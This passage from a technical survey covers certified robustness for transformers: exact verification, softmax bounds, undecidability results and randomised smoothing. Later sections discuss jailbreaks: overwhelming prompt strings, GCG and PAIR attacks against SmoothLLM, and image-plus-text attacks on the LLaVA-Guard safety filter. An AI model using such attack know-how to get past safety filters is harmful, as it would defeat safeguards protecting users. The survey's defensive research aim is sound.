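An exact verifier would show whether a failure to certify reflects a real weakness. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents one for transformers that use sparsemax attention instead of softmax. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights add up to one. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the threshold is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas softmax gives about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

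Because sparsemax is piecewise linear, Liao and colleagues could encode the whole network exactly as an optimisation problem. Binary variables record which linear piece applies, and quadratic constraints represent the products of queries and keys. A commercial solver then searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

The transformer had one layer, two heads of dimension 4 and about 1,600 neurons. It used one second of highway driving data to predict whether a car was about to leave its lane. Although the attacker could change only the last of ten time steps, the problem had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables. The solver took 39 minutes on average on five test inputs. Better bounds on sparsemax and a search that started with small perturbations cut this to under four minutes.

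Liao and colleagues then trained five transformers and five similar-sized networks without attention, and checked each on 20 inputs with an ℓ1 budget of 0.01. The transformers were robust on 69 of the 100 inputs and the other networks on all 100. The transformers' remaining 31 inputs have real adversarial perturbations, with an average size of 0.0041, so a tighter verifier couldn't certify them. The result covers only one small task, but it fits the earlier finding that attention has no consistent advantage in robustness.

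Sparsemax was about as accurate as softmax here, so it is a reasonable choice for a new model that needs exact verification. However, the result does not provide a certificate for existing softmax models.

### Tighter bounds on softmax

The step-by-step approach of Shi and colleagues can give loose bounds even with two tokens. Suppose the tokens' scores differ by at most 2. When the scores are equal, the first token's weight is 0.5, but a refined version of the approach gives a linear upper bound of 0.91 at that point. This is worse than the constant bound of 0.88, the largest weight the token can have.

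*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) first encloses the whole softmax function between curves, then replaces the curves with lines. Its best upper curve has the value 0.67 at the same point. This curve bends downwards, so any tangent lies above it and is a valid upper bound that standard bound propagation can use.

Wei and colleagues tested this on the first 500 MNIST test images, using three adversarially trained models with one attention layer each. Each pair of numbers gives the share of images certified for an ℓ∞ perturbation budget, first with the older linear bounds and then with the best new ones.

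| Model | Heads × dimension | Clean accuracy | Certified at 4/256 | Certified at 6/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 × 4 | 89.2% | 74.0% → 84.0% | 61.2% → 76.4% |
| Medium | 3 × 12 | 98.2% | 60.0% → 84.6% | 11.0% → 46.0% |
| Big | 4 × 16 | 99.0% | 42.0% → 70.8% | 1.6% → 11.6% |

The biggest model is the most accurate and the hardest to certify. This may be because it is less robust or because its bounds are looser, and the certified shares can't distinguish between these explanations.

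On SST-2, a film-review dataset, the gains were small. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on the embeddings, the certified share rose from 45.0% to 47.2%, for a model with 74% clean accuracy. Unlike in a normal language transformer, attention in this model never compares one word with another. The model first combines the embeddings of 50 words into 16 numbers, then applies attention to two vectors made from those numbers. The MNIST models also have few tokens, either two or four.

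### The exact worst case for a box of scores

Before a verifier reaches softmax, it usually has a separate range for each score. It also has each attention weight's contribution to the margin, or a lower bound on it. For example, if three tokens have coefficients 1, 0 and −1, and each score lies between −1 and 1, the problem is to find the largest possible value of the first weight minus the third.

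Bounding the weights separately gives

largest p₁ = e/(e + 2e⁻¹) ≈ 0.787

smallest p₃ = e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 2e) ≈ 0.063

and a difference of 0.724. No set of scores reaches it. The first weight is largest when the second score is −1, but the third weight is smallest when the second score is 1.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that the true maximum lies at a corner of the box, where every score is at one end of its range. If all scores but one are fixed, the output either only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases, so that score can be moved to one end of its range without lowering the output. Doing this for each score in turn leads to a corner.

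With 196 tokens there are 2¹⁹⁶ corners, far too many to check. But the maximum always gives the tokens with the largest coefficients their highest scores and all the others their lowest, so after sorting the coefficients only 197 corners remain. In the example there are four:

| Scores | First weight minus third |
|---|---|
| (−1, −1, −1) | 0 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.680 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.405 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

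The exact maximum is therefore about 0.680. The smallest value, which a certificate needs, comes from the same procedure with the order reversed.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this step to CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers with ℓ∞ budgets. The first three rows below cover models with attention and a linear classifier, and include only images that the model classifies correctly. The last three cover a full block with a residual connection and a feed-forward network, and include all images.

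| Task | Clean accuracy | ε | Certified by CROWN | With the exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 99.2% | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 99.3% | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 87.5% | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, width 32 | 70.8% | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, width 16 | 67.2% | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
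| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, width 32 | 34.6% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The improvement is large for distinguishing a 0 from a 1, but with ten digits the verifier still fails on most images. For the full blocks, the verifier uses the better of the old and new bounds against each wrong class.

The exact softmax step also did well against slower methods. Branch and bound divides the set of allowed inputs into smaller parts and bounds each separately, which helps because the errors in products shrink quickly as the ranges narrow. On 24 small attention blocks, it certified 50.0% with up to ten minutes for each, while the exact softmax step certified 62.5% in a few hundredths of a second. But another method, which adjusts the slopes of the lines to each input, did better than the exact softmax step on a residual block at ε = 0.03, certifying 41.0% against 33.7%.

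These certificates are computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could in principle produce a false one. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe a slower version of the softmax step that rounds every number in the safe direction. In one of the Fashion-MNIST experiments, every positive bound was more than 0.0001 above zero, so only a fairly large rounding error could have produced a false certificate.

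### What score ranges leave out

This bound is the tightest that a verifier can prove from only the coefficients and a separate range for each score, because some combination of scores within those ranges attains it.

The scores are often related. If the first and third scores in the example are always equal, so are their weights, and the difference between the weights is 0. But the box still contains the point where one score is 1 and the other is −1, so the bound stays at 0.680.

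Scores and values are related too. Suppose a token's score and value are both x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and the only other token has score and value 0. When x is −1, the token gets only 27% of the attention, so the output is −0.27, which is the lowest it can be. A verifier that treats score and value as independent has to allow for a value of −1 with a score of 1, so its lower bound is −0.73.

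Each token's output also has its own worst case, and there may be no single input that produces all of them at once. The layers after attention add more errors. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured these sources of error in tiny models. In one with a single row of attention, the loose bounds on the values caused 0.157 of a total gap of 0.205. In another, the feed-forward part after attention caused a gap of 0.625 by itself. For models with full blocks, a better softmax bound alone won't be enough.

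### Proving that a model ignores its prompt

The certificates so far cover small changes to an input. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) studies changes of any size to part of a prompt. The prompt is a fixed string, followed by free text and a fixed last token. The fixed string "overwhelms" the model if the model predicts the same next token for every free text up to a given length.

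To prove this, the verifier first bounds the largest possible change W in any output score as the free text varies. If the most likely token leads the runner-up by more than 2W, the prediction can't change. Most of the work lies in bounding the free text's share of attention:

share ≤ F / (F + S)

F is the largest possible sum of the exponentials of the free tokens' scores, and S is the smallest possible sum for the fixed tokens. If the scores are known only to lie between −B and B, this becomes the earlier formula for added tokens. Using the trained weights can give a much smaller share, and a longer fixed string usually increases S.

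Stambler and colleagues tested a narrower version on a one-layer model with vectors of length 512, trained on news articles. The free text had to be a reordering of a given passage from *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*, and the fixed strings had up to 500 tokens. They proved that for some fixed strings, including repetitions of "what is it", no reordering changes the prediction. When the model went on to generate text after the *Hamlet* passage, the proof still held for repeated and random fixed strings, but it failed after a few generated tokens for fixed strings taken from news articles.

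Reordering words is a much weaker attack than choosing them freely. In a one-layer model without positional encoding, the attention output at the last token is a weighted sum that doesn't depend on word order, so the proof only had to bound the effect of the positional encoding. Another reason for caution before applying the certificates to ordinary transformers is that the formulas normalise each feature across all the tokens in the prompt, whereas standard layer normalisation works within each token.

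The result is a robustness certificate in the usual sense, but if the free text contains the user's question or a safety instruction, the certificate proves that the model ignores it. Stambler and colleagues give the example of two pieces of code that differ only in whether a variable is assigned before or after its first use. A model that gives the same answer for both can't find the bug. Stambler and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could use an overwhelming string as a jailbreak, to make a model disregard part of its instructions. Anyone who wants a proof of insensitivity therefore has to decide first which parts of the input should matter.

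### What no verifier can do

Better software can't remove every obstacle. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects text accepts any text at all. Many safety questions have this form, since they are about whether any input makes the model do something forbidden.

Sälzer and colleagues prove that whether a transformer accepts at least one text is undecidable for a class of transformers common in theoretical work, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every model in the class. These transformers accept text of any length and use hardmax attention, which divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. The proof uses a puzzle in which square tiles must cover a staircase-shaped region of unspecified size, and only certain tiles may be neighbours. For every such puzzle, Sälzer and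 colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that accepts exactly the texts that describe a valid solution. Two layers work out each tile's row and column, the third compares neighbours, and the fourth combines the results. A verifier that worked for all these transformers could therefore determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

The softmax case was still open in 2024. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), Sälzer and others have since proved undecidability for two-layer softmax transformers, but the one-layer case remains open.

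The question becomes decidable under either of two realistic restrictions:

| Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Text of at most n tokens, with time measured against n | NP-complete |
| The same, with time measured against the number of digits in n | NEXPTIME-complete (takes exponential time or worse) |
| Numbers with a fixed number of bits, text of any length | Decidable, but at least as hard as the row above |

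Fixed-width numbers help because the model can distinguish only finitely many situations. If it accepts a very long text, cutting out certain pieces doesn't change the result, so it also accepts some text below a maximum length. This maximum can be exponential in the size of the model.

Every deployed model has a maximum input length and fixed-width numbers, so undecidability doesn't apply to it, and in principle one could try every input. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token suffixes, which is too many to try in practice.

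The hardness results also concern the worst model in a class, and a particular trained model may be much easier to verify. The transformers constructed in the proofs solve puzzles or, in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), count to enormous numbers. That paper suggests looking for classes of transformers that can't do this and may be easier to verify. Exact verification is NP-complete even for simple networks without attention, yet verifiers for those networks have improved a great deal in the past decade. Sälzer and colleagues note that undecidability doesn't rule out incomplete methods. Bound propagation, for example, is consistent with the theorem because it sometimes gives no answer.

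However, nobody has proved that training produces models that are easy to verify. The theorems make it unrealistic to expect one tool that always settles the question quickly, but current tools fail on a three-layer sentiment classifier because their bounds are loose, not because of the theorems.

### How small the certified models are

| Work | Attention | Largest model in the main tests | Test and budget | Result |
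|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | softmax | 3 layers, width 256 | Yelp, one embedding, ℓ2 | average radius 0.072 |
| Liao and colleagues | sparsemax | 1 layer, 1,600 neurons | lane departures, ℓ1, 0.01 | 69% robust |
| Wei and colleagues | softmax | 1 attention layer, 4 tokens | MNIST, ℓ∞, 4/256 | 70.8% certified |
| Stambler and colleagues | softmax | 1 layer, width 512 | reordered passages | proofs for individual prompts |
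| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | softmax | 1 block, width 32 | Fashion-MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.02 | 14.0% certified |

The attention and feed-forward matrices in the Fashion-MNIST block contain about 8,000 weights. The adversarially trained vision transformer with the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet has a billion, and the language models in the jailbreak experiments have seven or eight billion. Shi and colleagues' three-layer model has about 1.6 million weights outside its embeddings, still thousands of times fewer than those language models have.

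Depth is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. On Yelp, going from two layers to three roughly halved the certified radius. If every layer after the third did the same, a 12-layer model would have a radius of about 0.00014. Stambler and colleagues likewise say their bounds would be too loose to be useful for deeper models. Standard layer normalisation makes this worse, and Shi and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi all avoided it in their main tests.

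Designing a model for certification seems to help more than improving the verifier. CertViT, which uses attention with a Lipschitz bound, certified 33.1% of colour CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean budget of 0.14. Verification with the exact softmax step certified 2.6% of greyscale images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. The comparison is rough because the ℓ∞ budget allows Euclidean changes of up to 0.32, and the greyscale model classified only 34.6% of clean images correctly.

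For text, a certificate for one word covers a substitute only if the substitute's embedding lies inside the certified ball. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still uses this kind of ball to represent synonym replacement.

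## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

Verifiers lose precision on deeper networks because they have to track a perturbation through every operation. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box and taking a vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the input.

### From votes to a radius

For images the noise is usually Gaussian, which means that every pixel value gets an independent random change with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, state the standard result for two classes, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The answer stays the same under every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

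certified radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. With more classes, and a probability of p₂ for the runner-up, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, both formulas give 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the clean image and one around the attacked image. If the attack moves the image by a distance δ that is small compared with σ, the clouds mostly overlap. The worst possible model gives the winning answer only on the copies that the attack makes relatively less likely. For Gaussian noise, these lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even for this model, the winning answer keeps a probability of

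Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ )

In the example, this falls from 0.99 to 0.91 at δ = 0.5, to 0.63 at δ = 1 and to 0.50 at δ = 1.16.

The argument uses no fact about the model except p, so the transformer's size, softmax attention and layer normalisation don't matter. For the same reason, the certificate covers only the vote. Suppose a transformer misclassifies a single altered image and no others nearby. Random noise practically never produces exactly that image, so the vote is unaffected and the certificate is valid, but the transformer still misclassifies the image when run on it without noise.

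Since p is unknown, the software uses a lower confidence limit instead. If all n votes agree and the user accepts a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, the limit is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is then 0.75 for 100 votes, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.60 for 10,000. When the system is in use, it also takes only a finite number of votes on the attacked input. Near the edge of the radius, the true vote shares may be almost equal, so a small number of votes can pick the wrong answer even though the certificate is correct.

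### Smoothed image classifiers

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so early smoothing methods had to train it on them. In 2020, Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that the certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together are another model that receives noisy inputs.

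In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, as the denoiser. They matched the smoothing noise to one step of the diffusion process and denoised each noisy copy once. With a vision transformer as the classifier and no retraining, they certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at a Euclidean budget of 0.5. LipNeXt, the attention-free model with a built-in Lipschitz bound, certifies 41.2% at a budget less than a third as large, although its certificates involve no sampling. Much more robustness may be possible, since the adversarially trained ViT-g/14 kept 70.4% accuracy under attack at a budget of 2, though without proof.

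*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still started from the 2022 set-up, with a BEiT transformer that classifies 88.6% of clean photographs correctly. It tested larger noise levels (σ from 1 to 2). Denoising each copy five times and taking a vote raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The tests used 250 photographs, so differences of a few percentage points between methods could be due to chance.

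Gaussian smoothing is much less useful for ℓ∞ budgets. For a 224-pixel colour image, a Euclidean radius of 1.16 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.003, less than one brightness level out of 255. The usual test allows each pixel value to change by four levels, which can add up to a Euclidean distance of 6.1. To certify that distance with p = 0.99, σ would have to be 2.6, more than twice the full range of a pixel value, and the noise would obscure almost all of the picture.

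### Masking and deleting words

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words, so smoothing methods for text hide, delete or replace some of them at random. With masking, the model sees only s of the n words. If an attacker has replaced d words, the probability that the model sees at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Whenever the model sees none of the replaced words, its input is the same as before the attack, so the attack can shift the vote by at most Δ. Suppose the model sees 10 of 100 words and gives the winning answer 99% of the time. For six replaced words, Δ is 0.48, so the winning answer keeps 51% and the certificate covers six replacements. If the model saw 50 words, one replacement could already overturn the vote.

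This certificate covers only replacements. Edit distance also counts insertions and deletions, and random deletion can certify robustness to all three. Suppose the smoothing deletes each word with probability 0.9 and the attacker inserts one word. With probability 0.9 the smoothing deletes the inserted word, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as before the attack. A winning share of 0.99 therefore stays at least 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89, and it is still above one half after six insertions.

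Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and remain recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the deletion rate depend on length. For film reviews, it deletes 90% of the words in a review of average length (231 words) and about 98% in a 1,000-word review, which leaves about 23 words in both cases. The proof is harder than for a fixed rate because an attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate. A second version, AdaptDel+, uses the training data to choose how many words to keep for each range of lengths.

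The table gives clean accuracy and the average certified radius in edits, counting misclassified texts as zero. All the models are versions of RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. The fixed-rate method is CERT-ED, from 2024.

| Task | Unsmoothed accuracy | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
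| SpamAssassin emails | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

Huang and colleagues report that the average radius grew by more than 50%, but almost all of that gain comes from AdaptDel+ on spam and news. These texts probably contain clues throughout, so a few words left after deletion are enough to classify them, whereas a review's rating can depend on a single phrase.

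More deletion gives larger radii and lower accuracy. On IMDB, raising AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95% increased the average radius from 0.34 to 4.26 edits, while clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.3%. Each certificate required 5,000 runs of the model, which took two to four seconds on one A100 graphics processor. This is practical for RoBERTa but not for a large language model that writes long answers.

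Real attacks often make more edits than the certificates cover. On 200 IMDB reviews, the word-replacement attack TextFooler cut AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5%. It cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained model without smoothing from 94.0% to 10.0%.

### Replacing words with synonyms

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to keep the noisy texts readable. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The method then replaces random words with synonyms, groups the resulting sentences by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier and 1,000 noisy copies per input, the average radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 (film reviews), 3.51 on AG News (news topics) and 1.16 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Masking gave average radii of 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. CluCERT generated and processed the copies about 6.8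 times as fast as an earlier method that used a language model to fill in the masked words.

CluCERT's radii are better read as estimates than certificates. The general bound allows an attack to shift the vote by at most γΔ, where γ is the greatest probability that the prediction changes when the model's input includes an altered word. Since γ is unknown, CluCERT substitutes the winning answer's share of the vote. CluCERT acknowledges in an appendix that this requires an independence assumption, which an attacker has an incentive to violate by changing the words that most affect the prediction.

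The proof also assumes that the noisy text is the same before and after the attack whenever the attacker changed only hidden words. But CluCERT replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary, so each replacement depends on the original word. Counting only the largest group changes the voting probabilities again, and the bound on the shift doesn't cover this. The radius also applies to the shortened text, and one edit to the original text could change which words the language model keeps, altering several words of the shortened text at once.

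### What SmoothLLM assumes and what it proves

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses smoothing to defend against jailbreaks. It makes N copies of a prompt and changes a share of the characters, chosen at random, in each one. A judge marks the model's answer to each copy as a jailbreak or not, and the defence returns one of the answers in the majority group.

The theorem assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. It then gives the probability that random changes to the prompt alter at least k characters of the suffix. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, 24 random changes and k = 8, about 86% of the copies stop the attack, and voting over ten copies stops it about 99.9% of the time. The theorem does not prove that any actual suffix is k-unstable.

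Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. The attacks' success rate fell as more characters changed but didn't reach zero. For one attack on Llama-2, their fitted curve gives a success rate of about 2.7% after eight changes and levels off at 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with at most a small probability, such as 5%, estimated from known attacks.

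That is more realistic, but the estimate is an average over many suffixes, while the theorem needs the limit to hold for the particular suffix in the prompt. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the changes, in which case the majority vote stops nearly all suffixes. It could also mean that 5% of suffixes survive almost any change. The vote doesn't stop those, and an attacker can search for them.

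In Robey and colleagues' experiments, SmoothLLM with random character replacements and more than six copies reduced the success rate of GCG to below 1% on both Llama-2 and Vicuna. Attacks adapted to the defence did no better. On Vicuna and GPT-4, PAIR, which doesn't use a suffix, still succeeded about half as often as it did without the defence. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, the defence also lowered Llama-2's accuracy on a common-sense test from 76.7% to 70.3%.

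*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the fragility assumption by certifying a safety detector instead of the chatbot. The detector's score is the share of noisy copies of a prompt that it flags. For a given number of edits, the method calculates how much the probability of each noisy text changes, then assumes that the detector fails wherever this would lower the score most. If the score stays above the threshold, no attack within that number of edits can get past the detector. The certificate doesn't cover harmful prompts that the detector misses before any edits.

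### Reducing open-ended answers to a vote

Two language-model answers are rarely identical, so a vote over whole answers would almost never produce a winner. Seferis and colleagues therefore sort the answers into a few classes. A second model, the judge, can label each answer harmful or harmless, or group answers that mean the same thing. For a robot, the classes can be its possible commands.

They tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA 1.6, which answers questions about images, with Gemma 2 as the judge. The text was a fixed harmful request, and the attacker could change only the image. With σ = 0.5, 100 noisy copies gave about 60% of the average radius that 1,000 copies gave. This is close to the ratio for unanimous votes, where the radii are 0.75 and 1.23. On four A100 processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. Some requests got no certificate because LLaVA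 mostly complied with them.

The vote certifies the judge's label, which can be wrong. If the judge errs at the same rate ε in both directions and labels a share q of the answers harmless, the true share is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For q above one half, this is at least q, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that an unknown error rate below 50% does not invalidate the certificate. This conclusion can fail if the judge mislabels harmful answers more often than harmless ones. Suppose only a third of the answers are harmless, and the judge labels all of these correctly but also labels 40% of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 60% of all answers harmless, and the vote certifies a model that usually gives harmful answers.

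Even with a perfect judge, some answers can be harmful when the majority are harmless. A system therefore has to choose the answer it shows the user from the majority, as SmoothLLM does, because one chosen at random from all the answers could be harmful.

### Certifying an image and its text together

An attacker who can edit both the image and the text may succeed where each edit alone would fail. Suppose a text edit could lower a winning share from 0.99 to 0.60, and an image perturbation could do the same. Either one alone leaves the majority unchanged. But if the image perturbation is applied after the text edit has lowered the share to 0.60, the Gaussian formula guarantees a share of only 0.03.

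Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, calculate exactly the lowest share that the winning answer can have after both attacks, given its clean share. For every noisy image-text pair, the attack changes the likelihood of the text by one factor and that of the image by another. The method multiplies these two factors. The worst possible model gives the winning answer only on pairs whose product is below a threshold. Solving one equation gives this threshold, and with it the lowest share.

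They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter, using memes whose image and text were each harmless alone but unsafe together. On 100 memes for which at least one method gave a certificate, the average image radius was 3.99 for image attacks alone and 3.76 if the attacker could also append one token. The method could certify an average of 3.07 appended tokens, far below the 20 or more in a typical GCG suffix. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average fell to 0.33.

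The image radii look large partly because the filter has an unusually low threshold. It flags an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, instead of more than half. With σ = 1, an input whose copies look unsafe half the time gets a radius of 3.9 under this rule and zero under a majority vote. Such a filter will also flag many harmless inputs that occasionally look unsafe when noisy. Showing with 99% confidence that an input is below the threshold takes about 100,000 copies, none of which look unsafe. Each certificate used 10,000 copies and took about 500 seconds to compute on an H100 processor.

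When tokens are appended to a prompt, the smoothing adds noise only to this suffix, which preserves the meaning of the original prompt. The filter therefore requires the position where the original prompt ends, which an ordinary chat message doesn't mark.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

The number of edits is also a poor measure of whether a text's meaning has changed. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A paraphrase of a 231-word film review can change most of its words, but AdaptDel's average certificate for these reviews covers fewer than three edits. Increasing the deletion rate until the certificate covered a full paraphrase would leave the classifier almost no text to classify.

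A larger edit radius isn't always better. Any certificate with a radius of one or more guarantees that adding "not" to a review won't change the predicted label, even when the label should change.
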